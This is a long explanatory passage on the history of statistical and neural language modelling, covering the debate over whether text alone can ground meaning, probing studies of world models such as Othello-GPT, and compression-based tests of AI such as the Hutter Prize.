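The IBM program set its weights by testing them on text it had left out of the counting. Another method, back-off, uses the trigram count if there is one and otherwise uses the count for the shorter sequence.

Smoothing doesn't let a model use words that are too far back. In "She took the violin out of its case and began to", a reader expects "play". A trigram model uses only the last two words, "began to", which "cry" or "rain" could follow just as well. To take "violin" into account, the model would have to count nine-word sequences, of which about 5 × 10³⁸ are possible.

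### Why progress looked exhausted

Brown and colleagues tested their trigram model on the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 samples of prose published in 1961. It needed 1.75 bits per character, against Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 for people. The comparison is rough, because the IBM model also had to predict capital letters and punctuation. Still, at about 5.9 characters per word, the difference of 0.45 bits comes to some 2.6 bits per word, which makes the model's perplexity per word about six times as high.

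They thought the trigram model seemed "almost moronic" as a theory of language, since it ignored meaning and most of grammar, and they challenged linguists to beat its score. Some early attempts were discouraging. Rosenfeld described a program that could use any of the previous 20 words to predict the next one. It took many months to train, and its perplexity was only 4 per cent lower than a trigram model's. He said that cuts of 5 per cent usually made no practical difference, and that cuts of 30 per cent or more were rare.

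Adding more text also seemed to be helping less. Rosenfeld wrote that improvement was levelling off, and cited an informal IBM estimate that trigram models would stop benefiting after a few billion words. Researchers already had that much of some kinds of text. Text of the wrong kind helped little. For modelling casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of transcribed calls were much better than 140 million words of broadcast news.

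People, however, could easily improve on a model's predictions, apparently by using common sense and knowledge of the subject. Rosenfeld concluded that researchers should put human knowledge of language into the models, as initial assumptions that enough data could override. Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's work on speech recognition, wanted to "put language back into language modeling".

Rosenfeld's forecast was about the models then in use, and it held up fairly well for them. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described how Google trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion words, over 3,000 times as many as IBM had used. The paper introduced a crude method called Stupid Backoff, which shortens any sequence it can't find in the training text and applies a fixed penalty. As the text grew, the method's results came close to those of the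 best standard smoothing. Larger models improved translation only slightly. As late as 2014, adding language models built from the web raised scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

### Evidence that text was not running out

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, had meanwhile found that four simple learning programs kept improving as they were trained on more text. The programs had to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so, as with a language model, nobody had to label the training data by hand. Banko and Brill used up to a billion words, a thousand times the largest amount anyone had used for this problem.

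All four algorithms that Banko and Brill tested were still improving at a billion words of training text, including one that looked only at the word before and the word after. Accuracy in choosing between "among" and "between" rose from 82 per cent with a million words to 90 per cent with a billion. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better to spend their time and money on collecting text than on inventing new algorithms.

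This doesn't contradict the IBM estimate, because the experiment stopped short of the few billion words at which trigram models were expected to level off. Each further improvement of about the same size also took ten times as much text. But the experiment did show that researchers who compared methods on a million words were learning little about how those methods would do on a billion.

### Models that ranked sentences

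Better prediction was not an end in itself for most of these researchers. They used a language model as one part of a larger system, in an arrangement that the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Statistical Language Modeling* calls the source-channel model. A speech recogniser looks for the word sequence W that makes the following product largest, where A is the recorded sound:

p(A | W) × p(W)

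A speech recogniser scores each candidate sentence by multiplying two factors, how well the words fit the sound and how probable the language model makes them. Suppose a noisy recording fits "the nail came late" twice as well as "the mail came late", but the language model makes "mail" 300 times as likely. The recogniser then scores "mail" 150 times higher. Translation programs used the same method to choose the most fluent of many candidate sentences, and spelling checkers used it to choose corrections.

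Nobody could usefully ask such a model a question. If someone gave a trigram model "What is the capital of France?" to continue, only the last two tokens, "France" and the question mark, would affect its answer. People therefore had little reason to think a language model might understand language.

Bar-Hillel's sentences about the pen and the inkstand, in which word order decides how to translate "pen", were still a problem for these models. A trigram model takes word order into account, but in "pen was in the inkstand" the two nouns are the first and last of five words, so no trigram contains both. Google's models counted five-word sequences, so they could connect the two nouns, but only if that exact sequence had appeared in their training text.

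### Neural networks, 2003 to 2016

Rosenfeld had complained that in most language models "bank" was no closer to "loan" than to "Brazil". In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal trained a neural network that learned a list of numbers for each word. The network used the preceding words' lists to predict the next word, and words with similar uses ended up with similar lists. After training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", such a network should treat "A dog was running in a room" as plausible, even though the sentences share no trigram.

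| Training text | Best n-gram model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 million words of mixed prose | 312 | 252 |
| about 14 million words of news | 117 | 109 |

The network's advantage in perplexity shrank from 19 per cent on the small text to 7 per cent on the larger news text. Training on the news text took three weeks on 40 processors, and at that speed the 583 million words IBM had used would have taken more than two years. In 2003 it was reasonable to see this as a lot of computing for a small improvement.

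Bengio's network still had a fixed window of a few words, a limit that recurrent networks such as LSTMs don't have. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported that combining several recurrent networks roughly halved perplexity compared with a standard n-gram model, and cut word errors by about 18 per cent in recognising speech read from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Comparing language models became easier in 2013, when Google researchers released the *1 Billion Word Language Model Benchmark*, a standard set of news text for training and testing. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google reported the results below.

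| Model | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word sequences, with smoothing | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| Recurrent network combined with n-gram features | 51.3 | 5.7 |
| Best single LSTM | 30.0 | 4.9 |
| Best combination of models | 23.7 | 4.6 |

The best single LSTM had less than half the perplexity of the n-gram model and used about a billion adjustable numbers to the n-gram model's 1.8 billion. It needed about 0.9 bits per character, assuming 5.5 characters per word (Shannon's average word length plus a space). This is within the range Shannon had measured for people, though his sample was too small and the texts too different to show that the network predicted as well as a person. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* had earlier put the entropy of English below 1.1 bits per character, a level the best language models of its time had not reached.

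### Which limits were real

Two of the obstacles were inherent in counting word sequences. A table of counts treats every word as unrelated to every other, so a thousand sentences about violins do not improve its predictions about cellos. It also covers only a fixed window of words, and each word added to the window multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary. More text could not have removed either limit. Neural networks got around both by learning from the text itself which words were alike, without the hand-written knowledge of language that Rosenfeld had recommended.

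Training was slow because of the computers rather than the method. Networks that took weeks to learn from 14 million words in 2003 could learn from nearly a billion in 2016, mostly because researchers had started to run them on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. Recurrent networks still had to process a text in order, a bottleneck that the transformer removed in 2017.

The way researchers used and tested the models also made it hard to see what they might be able to do. The sentences in Google's benchmark were in random order, so a model trained on it never got an answer following its question and was not trained to connect the two. Researchers valued low perplexity because it made a model more useful in a speech recogniser, and few of them tried talking to one.

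In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained a recurrent network on film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. It answered that a cat has four legs and a centipede has eight. When they asked about its job in two different ways, it answered first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor.

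## Does text carry enough information to build a model of the world?

The program that learned from film subtitles contradicted itself because it had learned only which lines of dialogue tend to follow which. A larger model might contradict itself less, but many philosophers and AI researchers thought that no amount of text could give a program a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which it can use for prediction. On this view, words can't mean anything to a machine until it has some contact with the things they stand for besides text about them.

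### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) challenged the claim that Roger Schank's restaurant programs literally understood stories. He imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same program understands none either.

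Many AI researchers answered Searle's Chinese room argument by saying that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But if the memorised program is a second system in the same head, it might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle found this idea absurd, and he relied more on intuition than on argument to reject it.

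Other critics wanted to connect the room to cameras and microphones. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle answered that these would supply "just more Chinese". His argument therefore counts equally against a robot with cameras and a program that only reads, so it doesn't support Rodney Brooks's plan to start with a body. It also doesn't predict that any ability will come late, because it assumes that the room answers perfectly. The narrow conclusion, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding.

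### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown symbols without explaining what any of them means. The task would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

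He also proposed a solution in which a system would learn from its senses to pick out categories such as horses, and attach names to them. It could then learn other words by description. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra after hearing only that it is a horse with stripes.

On Harnad's account, only some words need a direct link to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examined how many. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues estimated that about 1 per cent of a dictionary's words would be enough to define all the others. So even on this account, text could teach most of a vocabulary once a small share of the words had been linked to the world.

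*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate hand-written symbols, and that neural networks were part of his remedy. Ordinary text also contains more information than a dictionary, because it records how often people mention things together and in what circumstances. In 2018 Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook trained a program to translate between two languages without showing it any translated sentences. It learned the patterns of each language separately and matched them, which works because speakers of both languages talk about much the same world. Its translations were worse than those of programs trained on translated text, but it partly solved the version of Harnad's problem that he called difficult. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents his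 objection as a reason to think text is ungrounded.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as recovering that intent from the expression. They argued that because intents concern things outside language, a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning.

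They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. It does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

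Bender and Koller also told GPT-2 that a bear was chasing them and that they had only sticks. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Unlike Searle, they predicted that a text-only system would eventually fail in a way that showed it did not understand. This prediction has held up poorly. When the writer Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the same prompt later in 2020, some of its replies contained usable advice, and today's chatbots answer such questions easily. The web contains far more information about fighting bears than two islanders' gossip does.

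Bender and Koller argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that can generalise doesn't have to store every reply, just as it doesn't have to store each of Bar-Hillel's infinitely many facts.

Their claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a group of objects was better supported. In another of their examples, a model learns from English text and, separately, from photographs without captions. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping. Nothing in its training connects the word "dog" with any part of a picture.

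That connection may be easy to add, however. In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues at Brown University took a language model trained only on text and a separate network trained on images. Without changing either, they used captioned pictures to train a single linear layer, in effect a table of multipliers, that turned the image network's output into input for the language model. The combined system could describe pictures and answer questions about them. Such a simple link could hardly have worked if the two networks had organised their representations of dogs, grass and jumping quite differently.

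### A formal limit

Bender and Koller also doubted that a model could learn to run computer programs by reading their code. They conceded that tests written into the code, such as a line stating that a certain calculation should give 3, offer some evidence of what the code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined whether such evidence could ever be enough. Their learner can check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

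Suppose that every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. The learner can then go through all possible strings in a fixed order, asking whether each one equals the expression, and record the position of the first that does. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they are equal, so the learner can represent which expressions are equal using only these questions.

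Checks in a program's text are not always enough to reveal what its expressions mean if their values can change with the context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which each program picks a number n and checks whether it is less than a hidden number M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Suppose the learner tries 5, 80 and 1,000, and the check comes out true each time. M could be 1,001, or it could be infinite. The learner can try larger numbers, but as long as the checks keep coming out true, M could still be either finite or infinite. Gold's theorem about grammars uses a similar argument.

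The theorem applies to a learner that must be perfectly accurate on numbers of any size. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also say they proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. Running the programs wouldn't help, since each run only shows whether the check is true for one n. The theorem therefore shows that some facts can't be settled by any finite number of examples, whether the learner reads about them or observes them.

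### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made a more practical argument. In 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he compared the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen. He assumed two bytes for each word-piece of text. For the child he assumed 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about ten bytes a second:

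text: 10 trillion word-pieces × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes a second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count the child has received about 50 times as much data. In later talks LeCun assumed only one byte a second per fibre, and the text used for training had grown, so the two totals were about equal at 10¹⁴ bytes. He then emphasised that the child receives this much data in only four years, while reading the text would take a person several hundred thousand years.

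The number of bytes in data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. At LeCun's original rate, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives more than a billion bytes. The warning "the stove is hot" takes 16 bytes and may save the child from a burn. LeCun answers that repetitive data is useful because a program can learn only from patterns it can predict. That is a good reason to train on video, but it means his totals measure how much practice is available rather than how much knowledge the data contains.

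Other ways of counting give very different results. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but process only about ten in tasks such as typing or playing a video game. At ten bits a second, 16,000 hours comes to about 72 million bytes, and LeCun's figure for text is nearly 300,000 times larger. This isn't a fair measure of what a child learns either, but the estimates are too far apart for a comparison of bytes to settle much. Kelli, the blind girl whom Landau and Gleitman studied, learned to talk without any of the visual data.

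LeCun is right that text leaves out some information. Children see cloths fall and cups tip over thousands of times, in far more detail than anyone has written down.

### Why predicting text might be enough

The opposing case starts from the fact that people wrote the text, mostly about the world. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a language gives its learners thousands of ready-made abstractions. For example, anyone who learns number words acquires a system of exact numbers, which few people could invent themselves. They also argue that a sufficiently powerful program that has to predict recipes, diaries and scientific papers will do best by working out what produced them.

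A program could finish "I left the ice cream in the car all afternoon and it had" by remembering a similar sentence, but remembering helps less with sentences about butter on a radiator or a snowman in April. A program with limited room to store examples will predict more of these sentences correctly if it represents the fact that heat melts things.

Lupyan and colleagues say that a program trained on text learns the world as people see it, so it would presumably learn their mistakes too. It would also miss things that are too obvious to mention. For example, Bender and Koller note that writers seldom say a dog has four legs, though most dogs do. Lupyan and colleagues accept that nobody has run the most direct test of their view, which would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data.

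### Othello-GPT

Checking whether a program has recovered the world behind its text is easier when that world is small. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A square can therefore change colour many times, and the legal moves depend on the current state of the board.

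Li and colleagues wrote each Othello game as a list of the squares that the players chose, in order. They trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square in these lists, using a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square that starts empty. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because when they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, the error rate on all games rose only to 0.02 per cent.

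To find out whether the network represented the board, they trained probes. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from the network's internal numbers, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of those numbers, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the network's eight layers.

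| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 110,000 expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe can sometimes find information that a network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the network. Partway through its calculation, they changed its internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the calculation finish. If the network was using the information the probe found, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. It did just as well on 1,000 positions that can't occur in a legal game.

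*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours", linear probes worked, and the researchers could change the predicted moves by adding vectors to the network's activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

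*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the result with a creature that overhears people playing Othello and starts calling out legal moves. The players then discover that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the position on their board. Most people would conclude that it was keeping track of the game.

Othello-GPT is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a world model. But a list of Othello moves contains everything needed to work out the position, while a news story rarely contains everything needed to work out the situation it describes. The training was also very inefficient, since a person can learn the rules in a few minutes. And the model of the board may be untidy, since researchers who analysed such a network reported on LessWrong in 2024 that it seemed to work out the board from many separate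 rules of thumb, each covering a few squares.

### Places, colours and directions

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT looked for maps in Llama 2, a family of Meta language models trained on ordinary text. They fed the models the names of tens of thousands of places and fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On places left out of the fitting, the probe accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation around the world, but it did far worse within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures had died. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out an entire country, the predictions got worse, so the probe had learned part of the geography from the coordinates used to fit it. They had only limited evidence that the models use this map when they answer questions.

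Text also contains information about colour. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange their representations of colour words in a way related to how the colours look to people, with similar colours near each other. People born blind also learn from conversation which colours are alike.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could attach such an arrangement to something outside its training text. They typed small grids with one position marked, and labelled some of them with direction words such as "left". GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could often label directions that were missing from the examples. This also worked when they rotated all the directions together, so the model wasn't just reproducing grids from its training text. It did much worse when they matched words with positions at random. The model had learned from text how directions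 relate to one another, and a few examples connected the whole set to the grid.

### The New York that wasn't there

A system can predict well without an accurate model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. It nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe suggested that it kept track of where the taxi was. In a stricter test, the researchers compared pairs of routes that reached the same corner on the way to the same destination. The same continuations should be possible after both routes, but the model often treated them differently.

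The map implied by the answers of a model trained on taxi routes contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others at impossible angles. When researchers forced the taxi to take a wrong turn 1 per cent of the time, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds. Models trained on random routes formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because efficient routes use only some of the possible turns.

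In 2025 the same group trained a model on simulated orbits of planets. The model predicted the planets' positions well, but after extra training to output the forces on them, its results implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample of data to another.

These results seriously challenge the idea that accurate prediction proves a model understands its subject. They are weaker evidence that text contains too little information, because the taxi routes together covered the whole street map. The network scored well without assembling a consistent map from them.

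### What is missing and what is only slow

A program can't learn some things from text, even in principle. In 1964 the mathematics writer Martin Gardner discussed how people could explain left and right by radio to listeners on a distant planet, without referring to any object that both sides could see. This is hard because almost any description stays true if you swap left and right throughout. Physicists discovered in 1957 that certain radioactive decays do distinguish left from right, but the listeners would have to do the experiment themselves. A program also can't learn from text which cup is on the table in front of it now. But Patel and Pavlick's grids suggest that once a model has learned how words relate to one another, a small amount of contact with the world can establish what many of them refer to.

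Other knowledge is in the text but hard to extract, like the layout of New York. Some, like the force needed to scrub a pan, is written down so rarely that text is a very slow way to learn it.

LeCun has been too quick to claim that text can't teach ordinary physical facts. In a January 2022 interview, he argued that no text anywhere explains that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering this correctly. His critics often cite this example, and scores on commonsense tests support them. A model could still answer such questions correctly in words but fail when it has to control a hand.

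LeCun's view has changed little since. He left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build world models, because he thinks language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. His preferred design learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of the missing parts of a scene instead of every pixel, since nobody could predict the exact movement of each leaf on a tree.

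Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop, used this design in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Without any practice in the laboratories where Meta tested it, it could plan movements to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, and Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent. This is good evidence that watching video teaches something useful for handling objects. But a million hours is more than 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, and V-JEPA 2 was far less capable than a four-year-old. The comparison suggests that children have some advantage besides the amount they see, though it doesn't refute LeCun's argument about bytes, because the video was low in resolution and the model was small.

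Learning from video can also produce shallow models. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance trained video generators on simulations of moving and colliding balls. The generators were accurate on cases like those in their training data, but larger models and more data did little to help with speeds and sizes outside the training range. The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example, and they matched examples by colour before size or speed. When no training example matched both a ball's colour and its shape, a generator would keep the colour and turn the ball into a square.

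## Who expected that predicting text would produce intelligence?

Since the 1990s, a few researchers have argued that a program that could predict text exactly, one character at a time, would need the same knowledge as a person who understands it. LeCun holds nearly the opposite view. He wants programs to predict summaries because he thinks predicting every detail wastes effort. The researchers usually made their case in terms of compression, which means storing a file in fewer bits so that another program can restore it perfectly.

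### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Any program that predicts text can also compress it, using a method from the 1970s called arithmetic coding. The compressor divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible next words, giving each word a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share of the word that actually comes next, divides that share among the words that could follow, and repeats this to the end of the text. Then it stores a binary number from the last share.

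Suppose the text so far is "The sun sets in the", and a model gives "east" a probability of 1/4, "west" 1/4 and everything else 1/2. After "west", it gives a full stop a probability of 1/2. The compressor arranges these shares of probability in the order given.

| Text to encode | Share that the compressor keeps |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 to 1 |
| west | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| west, then a full stop | 0.25 to 0.375 |

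In binary, 0.25 is 0.010, and every binary number that begins with 0.010 lies in the last share, so the compressor only has to store the digits 010. The decompressor runs the same model and makes the same divisions, so it can find the share containing the number at each step and write out the word.

"West" and the full stop together had a probability of 1/8, so they took log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general, a text with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), rounding adds less than two bits to a whole text, however long it is. A model's cross-entropy is calculated the same way, so a model that scores 28 bits on "the kettle is hot" can compress that sentence to about 28 bits. Training a model to predict better therefore also trains it to compress better.

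Knowing a fact about the world shortens the code. When a text mentions where the sun sets, a model that gives "west" a probability of 15/16 can encode the word in 0.09 bits instead of 2, a saving of about 1.9 bits. But the decompressor has to contain the fact too. If that adds 40 bits to the program, it takes 21 such sentences to save more than the fact added.

The equivalence also works in reverse, because any compressor makes predictions. If adding "west" to a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer and adding "east" makes it 5 bits longer, the compressor in effect assigns "west" four times the probability of "east".

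### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, worked out what a perfect predictor would be. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he assigned every sequence of symbols a probability based on the lengths of the programs that produce it on a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, as in the weighted vote that Chater and Vitányi later used to study language learning.

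Suppose a sequence consists of 01 repeated 500 times. A program that prints 01 forever might be 50 bits long. One that prints it 500 times and then switches to all 1s needs extra instructions and might be 70 bits long. Both programs fit the sequence so far, but Solomonoff's predictor gives the shorter one 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much weight, so it predicts with near certainty that the next digit is 0.

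This predictor can never do much worse than the best program anyone could write. It adds up the weighted predictions of all programs, so its probability for a text is at least as large as any one program's contribution. For a program q that is L bits long,

predictor's probability ≥ 2^(−L) × q's probability

bits the predictor needs ≤ bits q needs + L

If someone could write an excellent predictor of English as a program of 10 million bits, Solomonoff's predictor would need at most 10 million bits more than that program, a little over a megabyte, to encode a text of any length.

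No computer can run this predictor, and Solomonoff wrote that his paper had "few rigorous results". His theory was about sequences in general, and nothing in it suggested that a practical machine should start with text.

Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, extended the theory in 2000 from predictors to agents. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses a Solomonoff-style predictor to work out what each action would lead to, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In Hutter's account, intelligence therefore requires planning as well as prediction.

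### Mahoney's alternative to the Turing test

In 1996 Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil used a neural network to predict each character of German newspaper articles from the characters before it, and used the predictions to compress the articles. The compressed files were smaller than those made by the standard programs of the time, but the method was about a thousand times slower. Schmidhuber and Heil called neural networks promising tools for compression.

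Matthew Mahoney of the Florida Institute of Technology made a bolder claim three years later. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as filling the blank in "Roses are ___?". He proposed compression as a test of AI that needs no human judges. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gives the argument in full:

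1. Assume that the judge and the human contestant in Turing's game agree on how probable every possible piece of text is, including whole conversations.
2. Assume that a machine can calculate these probabilities, as a perfect compressor would have to.
3. The probability that a person answers question q with answer a is then the probability of the text "q a" divided by the probability of q.
4. A machine that chooses its answers with these probabilities answers exactly as a person would, so the judge can't tell them apart.

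For example, if a text that begins "What colour is snow?" has a 90% chance of continuing with "White", the machine answers "White" nine times out of ten. People differ from one another, but Mahoney argued that this only helps the machine, because the judge will expect some variation.

The argument works for a perfect model of human text, but it doesn't show how a nearly perfect one would behave. A model could be a hundredth of a bit per character short of ideal and make all its mistakes on the questions a judge is likely to ask. Still, the third and fourth steps describe quite closely how a chatbot built on a language model works, and Mahoney published them years before anyone had a model good enough to try them.

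Mahoney shared the belief behind the term "AI-complete". He called text compression "AI-hard", meaning that solving it would solve every other AI problem that involves only text. Most people thought a problem of this kind should be left until last, but Mahoney saw this as a reason to work on predicting text directly.

His measurements gave him some encouragement. The best of seven compression programs needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, while people need at most 1.3. He also altered a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters within words, words within the text, or whole phrases. The performance of better compressors generally dropped more on the altered text, so they had been using some of the structure of English.

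In a progress report, *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, he wrote that "the AI problem is close to being solved" and estimated that solving it would take between 100 million and 10 billion characters of text. The lower figure is roughly what a child hears in its first five years. GPT-3 was trained on over a trillion characters, at least a hundred times his upper figure. He had the right kind of method but badly overestimated how efficiently programs would learn.

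### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Hutter offered a €50,000 prize fund for better compression of the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. He thought a perfect compressor of Wikipedia would have to understand everything in it. In 2020 he increased the text to a billion bytes and the fund to €500,000.

The contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates the idea with a passage about web pages from which Hutter removed twelve words. A reader can fill some gaps by matching patterns, such as copying a word that came before "documents" earlier. Filling gap 7, in "of which there are [7] types", takes counting, because the sentence goes on to list two. Other gaps are easy only for someone who knows the subject.

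The Hutter Prize score includes the size of the program as well as the compressed file, because otherwise somebody could put the whole text in the decompressor and submit an empty file. The program may use 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours on one of the contest's test machines, with no graphics processors. The table shows the starting point and the latest record for each file, taken from the contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*.

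| Text | Date | Total size | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million bytes | March 2006 | 18.3 million bytes | 1.47 |
| 100 million bytes | November 2017 | 15.3 million bytes | 1.22 |
| 1 billion bytes | July 2019 | 116.7 million bytes | 0.93 |
| 1 billion bytes | September 2024 | 110.8 million bytes | 0.89 |

The awards total about €38,000. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four prizes for the smaller file, and in the early days he cycled about 8 kilometres to reach a computer with enough memory.

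The rule about program size kept large neural networks out of the competition. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, has 70 billion adjustable numbers and takes up about 140 billion bytes. Delétang and colleagues found that it could compress the billion-byte file to 83 million bytes, a quarter less than the prize record, although its training text had included Wikipedia. Adding the model's size brings the total to about 140 times the size of the original file. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, calculates that a model a trillion bytes larger than its rival, and better by 0.01 bits per byte, would have to compress 800 trillion bytes to make up for its extra size.

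A network can avoid this problem by starting untrained and learning from the text as it compresses it. The decompressor learns from the same text in the same order, so the file has to include the short training program but not the trained network. The French programmer Fabrice Bellard did this with a transformer in 2021 and beat the best conventional compressor, but his program used a graphics processor and was too slow for the prize.

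Hutter set his limits because he wanted to reward ideas rather than spending, and because he worried that graphics processors favour methods that suit their hardware. Mahoney also defended the small file. He estimated that a person processes about a billion characters of language in a lifetime, and thought that with far more text a program could count phrases instead of learning rules. That fairly described Google's n-gram models, but neural networks learned to handle new sentences better as they trained on more text, so the limit on text excluded the approach that worked. The essay on Branwen's site concludes that the prize has had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI".

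### Trivial detail and ignorant compressors

One objection to the approach was that most of the bits in a text encode spelling, typing errors and the choice between equally good words, which have little to do with understanding. Mahoney thought word choice accounted for few of the bits, since choosing among 1,000 ways to express an idea takes only about 10. Hutter answered that noise adds the same number of bits to every contestant's total, so it can't change who wins.

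He was right about the ranking, but a program's score changes very little when it gains knowledge, because most of the score depends on detail. At one bit per character, "The sun sets in the west" takes about 24 bits, and knowing the fact saves fewer than two. A contestant looking for a 1 per cent improvement had easier ways to get it than adding knowledge. The changes in the 2024 winner, *fx2-cmix*, included a new order for the Wikipedia articles and a better method for replacing words with short codes. One 2026 entry, *cmix-obias*, includes a trained network of only 23,002 bytes.

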